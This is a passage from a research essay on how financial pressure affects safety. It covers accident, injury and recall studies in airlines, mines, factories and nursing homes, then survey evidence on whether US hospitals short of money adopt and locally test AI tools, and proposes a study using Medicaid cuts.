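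Nursing homes sell for around $100,000 per bed despite reporting average earnings of only about $1,300 per bed, which suggests that buyers know about the hidden profits. When Gandhi and Olenski include the hidden profits and assets, the typical annual return on investment rises from 4.8% to 13.1%. They calculate that the hidden profits could have paid for 36% more registered-nurse hours per resident.

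Placing the building in a separate company also protects it from patients who sue. Gandhi and Olenski estimate that this reduces a home's malpractice costs by about a third, or $26,000 a year. Owners can thus deliberately create the judgment-proof problem described earlier, keeping their wealth while reducing the assets that a victim could claim.

Gandhi and Olenski argue that the financial limits on nursing homes' ability to improve care are overstated, and they cite Begley and Weagley as an example of this, but the two papers are easier to reconcile than that suggests. A home with no cash can't pay a supplier who wants money in advance, even if its owner is rich, unless the owner puts money back. KFF Health News' *Nursing Home Owners Drained Cash During Pandemic While Residents Deteriorated* reports that New York's attorney general has sued several owners, alleging that they kept millions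 that should have gone to patient care. If an owner has emptied a home's account, the residents face a real shortage of cash, but the owner's demands caused it.

Hidden profits most distort studies that compare organisations by reported margins. The problem extends beyond nursing homes, since 94% of American dialysis providers and 36% of home-health providers also do business with related companies. Bankruptcy filings and credit shocks are safer evidence because researchers can date them without relying on reported profits. But a filing shows only that the home couldn't pay its debts, and its owner may still have had the money.

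## Airlines, factories and recalls: does the pattern hold outside health care?

AI companies have little in common with hospitals and nursing homes. They set their own prices, and their revenue can multiply within a year or two. Many hospitals are nonprofit, whereas most AI developers answer to investors who expect a return, and some are preparing to go public. Some harm from AI is also harder to see than harm to patients. If financial pressure harmed people only in health care, the evidence would be of little use for judging AI companies.

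Airlines, mines and manufacturers are closer to AI companies in some of these ways, since most of them compete for customers and answer to shareholders. They also make it easier to tell the kinds of financial pressure apart, because a large listed manufacturer can have plenty of cash and still face demanding shareholders.

### Airlines with thin profits

An airline that postpones maintenance or shortens pilot training saves money immediately and will probably get through the year without a crash. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin in one year with its accidents in the next, so that the cost of an accident could not depress the profits used to predict it. She counted as an accident any event that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged the aircraft,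 and adjusted for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes that affected all airlines in a given year.

A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The average airline had 1.35 accidents a year, so it would have about one fewer accident every ten years.

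This estimate is marginally significant, but the effect became larger and more certain when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. Permanently bad managers might give an airline both low profits and many accidents, but they would not make its accidents rise after low-profit years. Most of the studies of hospital margins could not make this comparison.

The link was strongest at smaller airlines, where each additional percentage point of profit margin was associated with 2 to 3% fewer accidents. The figure for all airlines together was about 1%, and the largest airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents are too rare for the difference between small and large airlines to be certain, so Rose also examined incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. At small airlines between 1981 and 1986, each additional point of margin was associated with 4 to 8% fewer reported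 incidents. At the largest airlines, reported incidents rose with profits, but this doesn't show that profitable large airlines were more dangerous, because careful airlines may report more of their incidents.

Rose suggests that regulators may supervise the largest airlines more tightly, or that these airlines can borrow more easily. Her data could not separate scarce cash from limited liability or concern for reputation as explanations. She also left out commuter airlines, so her "small" airlines were small only by comparison. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, later used more data from the years after deregulation and again found more accidents where profits were lower.

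### Airlines close to their profit target

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found a different pattern at 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, an airline's chance of an accident was 7% lower for every 10% its results were above or below its profit goal. Airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past, and most dangerous when they were close to their goal.

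The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012) traces the idea to the behavioural theory of the firm, in which managers judge results against a goal instead of always seeking the highest profit. A small saving matters most to a manager who is about to just miss the goal. Madsen doubts that managers consciously decide to cut safety spending to reach a target.

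Rose and Madsen would both expect an airline to become more dangerous as its profits slip from excellent to adequate. If its profits then collapse, Rose's estimates imply still more accidents, while Madsen's imply fewer. Rose fitted a single slope for each size of airline, so she could not have detected a peak in accidents at middling profits. Madsen's data are also more recent and cover more airlines. But his result doesn't explain why an airline in deep trouble would be safer than one doing adequately. Perhaps its managers have given up on their profit target, or inspectors watch it more closely. If he is right, a regulator who inspected only the airlines with the lowest profits would miss the most dangerous ones.

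### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Companies in many industries can save money by neglecting worker safety. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, linked government injury records to the accounts of 2,251 listed American companies from 2002 to 2009. The records cover 25,380 workplaces, where about four in 100 employees were injured each year.

When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, injuries at a given workplace were 5.6% higher the following year. The average workplace had 353 employees and 15 injuries a year, so this amounts to about 0.8 more injuries. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose slightly more, by 6.5%. Future debt did not predict current injuries, which makes it less likely that injury costs were causing the debt to rise.

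Companies with more cash also had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when the researchers compared each workplace with itself over time. Lasting differences between companies, such as the quality of their managers, may therefore explain it. To find better evidence on cash, Cohn and Wardlaw turned to three events that changed how much money some companies had:

- **A tax holiday.** In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injuries at companies with foreign profits fell by about 2.4% relative to similar workplaces.
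- **The financial crisis.** Injuries rose by about 2.8% at companies that had a lot of debt due in 2008.
- **Oil prices.** When oil companies earned more, injuries fell at their workplaces outside the oil business. A doubling of the oil price reduced them by about 2%.

In the first two cases, the money at stake was about 4% of a company's assets. The researchers scale all three results up to a much larger change in cash flow, 14.6% of assets, which gives effects of 8.4 to 11.9%. The smaller figures are closer to what they observed.

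The tax holiday is the best of the three tests because injury trends at the two groups of workplaces were almost the same before it. Before the financial crisis, the trends differed markedly, and the oil test covers only 150 workplaces at 19 companies. Still, an alternative explanation would have to account for similar results from three unrelated events.

Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs a company roughly $99,000 through lost working time, higher wages for risky jobs and other expenses. They warn that this figure is very approximate, but a large listed company can clearly afford it, so limited liability is a poor explanation for the injuries. A shortage of cash explains them better. Safety spending pays off slowly and its benefits are hard to measure, so a company that needs money now may cut it even when it would pay for itself.

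Pressure from lenders can have the same effect. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became more dangerous after companies broke their loan conditions and lenders gained control, which the researchers attribute to pressure to cut costs. In the oil-well study described earlier, strict loan conditions discouraged companies from gambling on new fields, so lenders may make a company's investments safer while making its workplaces more dangerous.

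Cohn and Wardlaw report that one earlier study, Filer and Golbe (2003), instead found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. Its sample was small, and it did not compare each company with itself over time. Companies may also cut safety in ways that hurt workers without breaking any rule an inspector would check.

### Rich companies with forecasts to meet

A shortage of money can't explain why some profitable companies also injure more workers. A listed company's share price can drop sharply if its earnings fall short of analysts' forecasts. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), a summary by the researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives the example of eBay in late 2004. The company was highly profitable, but its shares fell 22% after it missed a forecast by one cent.

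In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) found that injury rates at American workplaces were about 12% higher when the company had just met or narrowly beaten its earnings forecast than when it had missed the forecast or beaten it comfortably. Madsen found much the same pattern in airline accidents.

The danger might peak near the forecast because a small cut can close a small shortfall. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and analysts expect earnings of $1.00 a share. If it is on course for 99 cents, it can reach the forecast by saving $1 million, perhaps by cancelling training. At 90 cents, it would have to save $10 million, and cancelling the training would not be enough. At $1.10, it would not need to save anything to reach the forecast.

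Caskey and Ozel found signs of two ways that pressure to meet forecasts raises injuries. Among companies that just met forecasts, injuries were higher where the company had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. They were also higher where employees produced more, probably because people were working faster or longer, which could happen without any cut to the safety budget.

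The link was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and at companies with large government contracts, which they can lose if their safety record is poor. These differences support the view that the companies were trading safety for earnings, because injuries rose least where they cost the company most. But because the forecasts weren't assigned at random, companies that just meet them may also differ in other ways, such as being especially busy.

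Financial pressure can lead even a rich company to cut corners on safety. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. Investigators found that intense pressure to cut costs had led managers to drop a replacement pressure valve from draft budgets in each of the previous two years. BP, then among the world's most profitable companies, could easily have paid for the valve.

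### When business is good

High demand can make a company less careful even as it gets richer. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied American metal mines, whose income depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and safety violations increased substantially. But when a mine received more cash without a stronger reason to produce, injuries fell.

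This result separates two effects that usually occur together. More money makes a precaution easier to afford, which lowers λ in the earlier inequality. A higher price also makes it more expensive to stop work for a repair or a training session, which raises c. The second effect, a form of delay cost, was stronger in the mines, and a company with a popular AI model could face it too.

*Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry* found a similar pattern in car factories. Cars built in plants running above full capacity were associated with more than eight additional recalls, costing their makers $167 million. The recalls may partly reflect the kinds of car in high demand, so this evidence is weaker than the mining study's.

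### Debt and product recalls

A product defect, such as lead in a toy, can be harder for customers to notice than a missing machine guard is for employees. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that American companies with higher leverage, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall products, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Recalls also increased after two events that suddenly reduced cash flow across whole industries, and among companies with large debts due when the financial crisis began.

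An early draft by the same researchers, *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2013), covers 816 recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and other goods by listed companies between 2006 and 2010. After a recall, the company's share price fell by an average of 1.72%, a loss of about $286 million in market value. Investors therefore penalize companies for defects, but only after the defects become public.

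The draft also found more recalls at companies with a larger market share, which resembles the result for hospitals after the bank stress tests. It found fewer recalls where long-term institutional investors owned more of the company, which suggests that the owners' patience matters as well as the company's level of debt.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger because a company has to notice a defect and act on it. A company short of cash has a reason to delay an expensive recall. If some did, Kini and colleagues may have underestimated how much debt increases the number of dangerous products. Severe recalls also increased, which is useful evidence because they are harder to avoid.

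### Buyouts that made work safer

There were fewer workplace injuries after private equity buyouts, even though buyouts load companies with debt and Cohn and Wardlaw's results would therefore lead us to expect more. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, followed 395 workplaces belonging to 114 listed American companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. They compared each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, from four years before the buyout to four years after.

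Injuries fell by 11.1 to 15.0% relative to the other workplaces, starting in the second year and lasting through at least the fourth. The chance that a surprise government inspection uncovered a serious violation also dropped by 22 to 29%, which would not be expected if the new owners had simply stopped reporting injuries. The owners cut more jobs at the safer workplaces, so the fall in injuries did not come mainly from closing down dangerous work.

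Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more information and monitored operations more closely. One said that private equity owners sometimes expected earnings to fall for the first two years because they were investing in improvements, and that a listed company could not do this. On this account, a buyout frees managers from quarterly forecasts and gives safety spending time to produce results.

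Some of the data support this account. Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed and at those whose shareholders traded often. They did not fall after buyouts of companies that were already private, although that sample had only 108 workplaces. Analysts tend to follow large companies, but company size made no difference to the fall in injuries, so it is probably not the explanation. Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found the reverse change in American coal mines, where safety worsened under stock-market ownership, mainly in the mines whose productivity rose most.

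But relief from pressure to meet forecasts probably explains only part of the improvement. If a quarter of these companies had been just meeting their forecasts in a typical year, removing the 12% higher injury rate that Caskey and Ozel found at such companies would reduce total injuries by about 3%. Closer monitoring may account for much of the rest. The executives also had an interest in praising buyouts. *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2018), an earlier draft, linked the fall directly to relief from short-term market pressure, but the 2020 version calls such conclusions speculative.

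Debt still seems to have been harmful, since injuries fell less where debt had risen more, though this result is only marginally significant. The benefits of the buyout apparently outweighed this harm in factories but not in nursing homes, perhaps because worse care costs a nursing home's owner less than injuries cost a factory's owner. When a worker is injured, the factory's owner loses production, pays more for insurance and may be fined, while families may never learn that a relative died because a nursing home had too few staff.

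### What sorts the results

The table sets the main findings beside two from health care.

| Industry | Pressure | Effect on harm | Size | Can customers see the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines, Rose | Low profits | More accidents | 7.4% for 7.6 points of margin | Crashes, but not poor maintenance |
| Airlines, Madsen | Profits near the target | More accidents | 7% for each 10% closer to the target | Crashes, but not poor maintenance |
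| Listed companies, Cohn and Wardlaw | Debt | More injuries | 5.6% for 22 points of debt | Rarely |
| Listed companies, Cohn and Wardlaw | Loss of cash | More injuries | 2 to 3% for 4% of assets | Rarely |
| Listed companies, Caskey and Ozel | Owners' earnings expectations | More injuries | About 12% | Rarely |
| Metal mines, Charles and colleagues | High cost of stopping work | More injuries | Substantial | Rarely |
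| Consumer goods, Kini and colleagues | Debt | More recalls | Also more severe | After the recall |
| Listed companies after a buyout, Cohn and colleagues | New owners and more debt, but no quarterly forecasts | Fewer injuries | 11 to 15% | Rarely |
| Hospitals with dearer loans | Scarce credit | More readmissions after heart attacks | 2.6% | Rarely |
| Nursing homes after a buyout | New owners and more debt | More deaths | 2% or 11%, depending on the method | Rarely |

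Shortage of money doesn't explain these results well, because injuries rose not only at indebted companies but also at mines when prices were high and at profitable companies trying to meet forecasts. Visibility to customers doesn't explain them well either. Cohn and Wardlaw note that financially distressed airlines in Phillips and Sertsios' study lost more luggage and landed late more often, which passengers notice immediately.

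The findings differ most clearly by whether a company gains from skipping a precaution well before it has to pay for the harm. Unions, insurance costs and government contracts make injuries expensive sooner, and earnings forecasts had a weaker effect where these pressures were strong. Tight supervision may also make harm expensive sooner for the largest airlines. After a buyout, a listed company has several years, rather than a few months, to recover what it spends on safety. Late flights and lost luggage fit this pattern less well, unless a distressed airline cares more about surviving the month than about keeping its passengers. No study has directly tested the effect of this delay across industries, but it would explain why rich companies can behave like poor ones when they have a deadline.

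## How hospitals and other firms adopt and check AI when money is tight

A hospital that turns on AI software without testing it saves staff time immediately, and if the software later harms a patient, people may never trace the harm back to it. A hospital short of money therefore has a reason to skip the test. But it may be unable to afford software that would need testing in the first place. Financial pressure can affect whether a hospital adopts AI, what it uses the AI for and whether it tests the software, and these effects need not be in the same direction.

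Most of the evidence comes from the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey of US hospitals. It covers predictive AI, which estimates risks such as a patient's chance of developing sepsis, and generative AI, which produces text such as a draft of a doctor's notes. Hospitals often run both inside their electronic health record, the software that stores patients' charts.

### Who adopts AI

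In *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, Yang and Graetz (2026) studied the adoption of AI note-taking tools at 2,784 hospitals that use patient-record software from Epic, the largest US vendor. These tools listen to a conversation between doctor and patient and draft a note for the doctor to check. By June 2025, 62.6% of these hospitals had adopted one. The table shows adoption rates adjusted for size, ownership, location and other characteristics.

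| Hospitals ranked by | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Operating margin | 58.0% | 67.6% |
| Workload per employee | 61.7% | 73.1% |

A shortage of money seems to slow AI adoption, while having overstretched staff seems to speed it up. Many hospitals are both poor and short-staffed, but the study gives no separate figure for them.

The workload result is the less certain of the two. Yang and Graetz measured workload by dividing a hospital's total outpatient visits and inpatient days by its number of full-time staff. A fifteen-minute visit counts as much as a day in a hospital bed, so a hospital with many clinics scores high even if its staff aren't overworked. Such a hospital also has the most to gain from software that writes up visits.

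The national surveys also show that hospitals with higher operating margins adopt more AI. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI built into their record software in 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 61% did a year later. Including tools that run separately from the record software, 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 69% used predictive AI. Hospitals in the top fifth for operating margin were 10.6 percentage points more likely than the rest to use generative AI and 12.9 points more likely to use predictive AI.

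These estimates probably understate the long-run effect of hospitals' finances, because the researchers adjusted for which company supplied a hospital's record software. In 2024, 49% of Epic's customers used generative AI, against 3% of the customers of CPSI, which mainly serves small hospitals. A hospital that couldn't afford Epic ten years ago may lack AI today for that reason, and the adjustment removes this effect from the estimates.

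In Yang and Graetz's study, only 28.8% of for-profit hospitals had adopted AI note-taking, against 70.2% of nonprofits. A shortage of cash doesn't explain the gap, since for-profit hospitals generally have higher margins, according to Georgetown CHIR, a health-policy centre. Yang and Graetz suggest that hospitals may differ in their willingness to pay now for an uncertain return, which would fit pressure from owners. For-profit hospitals may mostly have adopted later. In 2024 only 6.5% of them used generative AI in their record software, but 51.4% planned to within a year. By 2025, for-profit and government hospitals did not differ significantly in their use of generative AI, according to Richwine and colleagues.

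Local competition seems to matter little to whether hospitals adopt AI. In *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, Chen and Yan (2026) found that hospitals in the most and least concentrated markets were almost equally likely to use generative AI. The estimated difference was 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about five points either way. They had expected hospitals with few rivals to adopt less AI because those hospitals had less to fear from falling behind. But they treated hospitals with the same owner as separate competitors, so some of the markets they classed as competitive may not have been.

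Hospitals with little money may soon adopt AI faster because the government is paying for it. Zionts and Tahir (2026), in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*, report that the $50 billion federal Rural Health Transformation Program will bring many new AI tools to rural areas, despite little evidence that they improve care there. Taylor (2026), in *AI use is growing in healthcare*, cites an Oklahoma researcher who argues for investing in facilities that lack the money to evaluate AI and introduce it safely. If grants cover the software but not the testing, hospitals that previously couldn't afford AI will adopt it without the money to check it.

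### What hospitals use it for

Among hospitals that used predictive AI, the share applying it to billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024. The share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%, while the share using it to predict risks for inpatients, the most common clinical use, stayed at about 92%. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used a slightly different sample and found a smaller increase in use for billing, of 19.9 points.

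Those percentages cover only hospitals with predictive AI. Among all hospitals, the share using AI for billing rose from about 24% in 2023 to about 43% in 2024, and Richwine and colleagues report 53% for 2025. Part of the last increase may come from a change in the survey, which by 2025 also covered AI that runs outside the record software.

Financial pressure is unlikely to explain the national increase in billing AI. Hospital margins had just recovered in 2023, and a 25-point jump in one year looks more like the arrival of new products. A hospital short of cash might well still start with billing, because billing software brings in money within months and managers can measure how much. A better test would be whether poor hospitals adopted billing AI faster than rich ones, but none of these studies reports that.

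Billing software is less likely to injure a patient than software that predicts sepsis, though it can overcharge people. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that hospitals using AI for billing were less likely to test their models than those using it to predict inpatients' risks. Billing was also the fastest-growing use.

### How many hospitals test their AI

A model that works well at one hospital can fail at another whose patients are older, poorer or sicker, and it can get worse over time as patients and treatments change. A hospital finds these problems by evaluating the model locally. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) describes one of the first national studies of how often hospitals do this, led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota. In 2023, 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on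 their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias, such as more false alarms for one group of patients than for another.

Other figures from the same survey are much higher. In 2024, 82% of users had tested for accuracy and 74% for bias. Most of the difference arises because Nong and her colleagues counted only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models, while the higher figures also include hospitals that had tested just a few.

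| Share of hospitals using predictive AI that tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most models for accuracy | 61–63% | 71% |
| At least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for bias | 44–45% | 57% |
| At least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |

Testing became more thorough, but mainly at hospitals that already tested to some extent. The share of hospitals that tested nothing, or did not know whether they tested, barely changed.

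In 2024, 15% of hospitals using models didn't know whether anyone had tested them for accuracy, and by subtraction only about 3% said that nobody had. For bias, 21% didn't know. The person who answers is usually the hospital's head of information technology, and if that person doesn't know of any tests, any that were done were probably not very thorough. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8% in the same year, though a change in how hospitals filled in the form could explain some of this sudden rise.

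Hospitals also decide for themselves what counts as a test. A hospital could say it tested a model after spending months comparing the model's predictions with what happened to patients, or after looking at a vendor report based on the hospital's data.

The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) includes the same questions about testing for generative AI. Richwine and colleagues analysed that year's answers but reported only on use. More than three-quarters of American hospitals now use generative AI, yet there seems to be no published national figure for how many test it. A survey by a hospital technology centre and a research company, reported in the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *AI adoption by health systems is outpacing governance, infrastructure and strategy* (2026), found significant gaps in how health systems validate their AI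 and in their environments for testing it.

### Which hospitals test less

In Nong's study, hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test their models for both accuracy and bias. So were hospitals that belonged to a larger health system and those that had built their own models. Nong worries that poorer hospitals buy "off the shelf" products that the developer may have designed for very different patients.

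Belonging to a system made a large difference. System hospitals tend to have higher margins than independent ones, so the comparison gives a rough idea of what happens where money is scarcer. The last column of the table is the share of hospitals that use predictive AI multiplied by the share of those users that had not tested most of it for accuracy or did not know whether they had.

| | Use predictive AI | Users that tested most models | All hospitals using mostly untested models |
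|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 2023 | 31% | 44% | 17% |
| Independent, 2024 | 37% | 41% | 22% |
| In a system, 2023 | 81% | 66% | 28% |
| In a system, 2024 | 86% | 76% | 21% |

Independent hospitals with AI were far less likely than system hospitals to test it. But most independent hospitals had no predictive AI in 2024, so as a group they were no more likely to be running untested AI. This protection is disappearing as more of them adopt AI. System hospitals also adopted more AI, but their testing improved faster.

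The table probably exaggerates the difference in testing. The survey question accepts tests on data from "your hospital or health system". A hospital in a chain can therefore count a test the chain ran on another hospital's patients, while an independent hospital has to run its own.

The same problem may explain a surprising result for for-profit hospitals. In 2024, 83% of those that used predictive AI had tested most of it for accuracy, compared with 72% of nonprofits and 53% of government hospitals. This is surprising because for-profit hospitals protected their patients less well after the 2008 credit shock. For-profit hospitals also reported identical rates of testing for accuracy and for bias in each year, 85% in 2023 and 83% in 2024, which suggests that a few large chains gave the same answers for all their hospitals. The chains may really have tested everything, but answers from so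 few companies are weak evidence of how profit affects safety.

### Reasons other than saving money

Some poor hospitals would not test more even if they had the money, because they have too few patients. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases. A hospital with 1,000 cases a year can measure that share to within about 2.5 percentage points. With 40 cases, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the hospital can't tell whether the model catches 70% or 90%. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (Brown and Davis, 2026) concludes that scarce, low-quality rural data make predictive models harder to evaluate well. By the definition used here, a hospital that skips an uninformative test isn't cutting corners. Pooling data with similar hospitals would help it more than a grant would.

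Hospitals that build their own models have the staff to test them, and building a model usually requires testing it. Richwine and colleagues found that among hospitals using predictive AI, those in the top fifth for margin were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have developed some of it themselves. So some of the link between money and testing may come from what rich hospitals buy and build, rather than from poor hospitals testing less to save money.

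A survey of 182 hospital leaders by Black Book Research, a market-research company, offers a little direct evidence on spending (Advisory Board, 2025). Large health systems planned to spend a median of 6.8% of their 2026 technology quality or safety budgets on overseeing AI, compared with 2.3% for small hospitals. If a small hospital had such a budget of $500,000, 2.3% would be $11,500, enough for a few weeks of an analyst's time. The sample is small, and market research of this kind is weak evidence. But a small hospital probably pays nearly as much as a large one to test the same model, so it could do much less even if it spent the same percentage.

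These studies show that poorer hospitals test AI less, which would be enough for a regulator deciding where to look first. But none of them compares the same hospital before and after it ran short of money, so they can't show that the shortage is the reason.

### Careful hospitals adopt later

Testing also takes time, and hospitals that test a lot seem to adopt new AI later. Everson and colleagues looked at whether hospitals checked most of their predictive models for accuracy, checked them for bias, and monitored them once in use. About 47% of hospitals that used such models did all three, and 33% did none.

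| Checks on most predictive models | Used generative AI in 2024 | Planned to within a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% |
| One | 61% | 18% |
| Two | 55% | 21% |
| Three | 40% | 40% |

Among hospitals that used generative AI or planned to within a year, those doing all three checks were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those doing one, after adjustment for other differences. This is what we would expect if checking delays adoption. But hospitals doing no checks were also slower to adopt than those doing one, perhaps because they lacked the staff to introduce new software. The hospitals most likely to rush were those in between, which had enough expertise to adopt generative AI but were less used to checking it.

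The checks covered older predictive models, so the careful hospitals may not have tested their generative AI any better. The testing also may not have caused any delay, since cautious managers might both test more and wait longer.

### Whether AI is replacing staff

Hospitals and nursing homes might use AI to replace nurses and doctors they can no longer afford. This would add the risk of software mistakes while leaving fewer people to notice them.

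Aydin, Agac and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption and Hospital Performance*, counted how many of five tasks, such as staff scheduling, each of 2,979 hospitals used AI for in 2022. Hospitals that used AI for all five had payrolls about 54% higher than hospitals of similar size that used it for none. We would expect lower payrolls if AI were mainly replacing staff, but the hospitals with more AI also treated more people. Their payroll was about 6% lower per admission and about 39% higher per inpatient day, so whether they spent more on staff for the same work depends on how the work is measured. The researchers adjusted only for the number of beds, so other differences between hospitals could explain the results. Teaching hospitals, for example, have both expensive staff and new technology. The data also predate most hospitals' use of generative AI.

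The link between workload and AI note-taking also has more than one possible explanation. Managers might buy the software to relieve exhausted doctors, or to avoid hiring more of them. Yang and Graetz's staffing data end in 2023, before many of the hospitals adopted the software, so the data can't show whether staffing fell afterward.

Even if nobody loses a job, AI can add work that overstretched staff are likely to skip. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and messaging, and found that tools with good average quality could still make serious errors and require a lot of checking. If a tool saves a doctor ten minutes on a note but the note takes five minutes to check, the doctor can save those five minutes too by skipping the check, usually without any bad consequences.

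To find out whether AI replaces staff, researchers would need to follow staffing before and after adoption and compare poor hospitals with rich ones. Nursing homes would be a good place to start because they must report daily staffing, but the surveys of AI use described here cover only hospitals. None of these studies measures whether patients suffer more harm at hospitals that don't test their AI.

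### Firms outside health care

There is much less evidence from other industries, and it concerns pressure to produce more or spend less rather than financial distress. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 software developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

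This is mildly reassuring, because a firm that had stopped checking properly would probably have had to reverse a larger share of its changes. But if the share stays the same while output doubles, the number of bad changes that have to be reversed also doubles, for example from 2 out of 100 to 4 out of 200. Developers also reverse only the mistakes they notice. A security flaw can go unnoticed for years, and weaker checking would make it less likely that anyone finds it.

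Cost also influences which AI models companies choose. The Record (2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, which found that American companies are adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Its examples include Airbnb and DoorDash, so the trend isn't limited to companies in financial trouble. The chairs consider it a security risk. A cheap model isn't necessarily less safe, and a company could spend some of the savings on testing, but whether companies do so is unknown. Outside hospitals, there seems to be no study of how companies' cash or debt relates to how they check their AI.

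### A study that could separate cause from correlation

Researchers could use the American budget law of 2025, which reduces federal spending on Medicaid, to study whether losing money makes hospitals test their AI less. As enacted, from 2027 the law requires many adults to work or study to keep their coverage, and from 2028 it tightens limits on the taxes and payments that many states use to fund hospitals. A hospital where 40% of patients have Medicaid will lose much more than one where 10% do. Researchers could compare AI testing at the two kinds of hospital, because Congress did not base the cuts on how hospitals use AI.

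Researchers could measure each hospital's exposure to the cuts by its share of Medicaid patients before the law, and its testing by the association's survey. On its 2026 form, the American Hospital Association (2026) again asks what share of predictive and generative AI a hospital has evaluated on its own data for accuracy, for bias and after introduction. Answers on predictive AI go back to 2023, and researchers can buy the data. They could then make a difference-in-differences comparison, as with the bank stress tests. If testing rose from 70% to 76% at hospitals with few Medicaid patients but fell from 60% to 58% at hospitals with many, they would estimate that the cuts reduced testing by eight percentage points.

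The study would have to deal with several problems:

- **Hospitals that stop adopting.** If the cuts lead poor hospitals to drop AI, the ones still using it may be the more careful ones, and testing would appear to improve. Researchers could avoid this by following only hospitals that already used AI before the cuts, or by counting untested AI as a share of all hospitals.
- **Grants that arrive at the same time.** The same law created the Rural Health Transformation Program, which sends money for AI to some of the hospitals losing Medicaid income. Urban hospitals would provide a cleaner comparison.
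- **Early reactions.** Congress passed the law in July 2025, while hospitals were filling in that year's survey, and some may have cut spending before they lost any money. The 2023 and 2024 surveys are safer as a starting point.
- **Different trends.** In 2024, hospitals with the most Medicaid patients were 4.9 points less likely than others to use generative AI or plan to. By 2025 there was no significant difference in use. Hospitals that are still catching up might test less for a while even without the cuts.
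- **Decisions by head offices.** Where a chain tests AI centrally, the chain's total loss of Medicaid income matters more than one hospital's.
- **Missing answers.** Only about half of hospitals respond, and those in trouble may stop responding.

A new certification could also widen the gap. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI, covering areas including monitoring and safety validation. If richer hospitals apply sooner, their testing will improve faster than poorer hospitals' testing for a reason unrelated to Medicaid.

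The sample is large enough to detect only a fairly big effect. About 2,200 hospitals answer the AI questions each year, and about four in five use AI. If a fifth of those AI users were heavily exposed to the cuts, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about eight points. Following the same hospitals over time would make the estimate more precise, but identical answers from hospitals in the same chain would make it less precise.

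Which tests hospitals drop would also help explain why they drop them. A hospital is more likely to discover that its sepsis model is inaccurate than that the model is worse for one group of patients, so the harm from bias is easier to ignore. If scarce cash is the cause, testing for bias should fall before testing for accuracy, as should monitoring after introduction, which costs money every year and rarely has a deadline. If all three stay the same while adoption slows, the cuts will have reduced how much AI poor hospitals use, but not how carefully they use it. The 2026 form also includes questions about whether hospitals routinely use AI to detect sepsis and to flag patients likely to fall. Researchers could link those answers to records of sepsis deaths and falls to find out whether untested software hurts patients.

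## Competition among AI developers: models and an experiment

Delay cost can make testing expensive for an AI developer even when it has plenty of cash.

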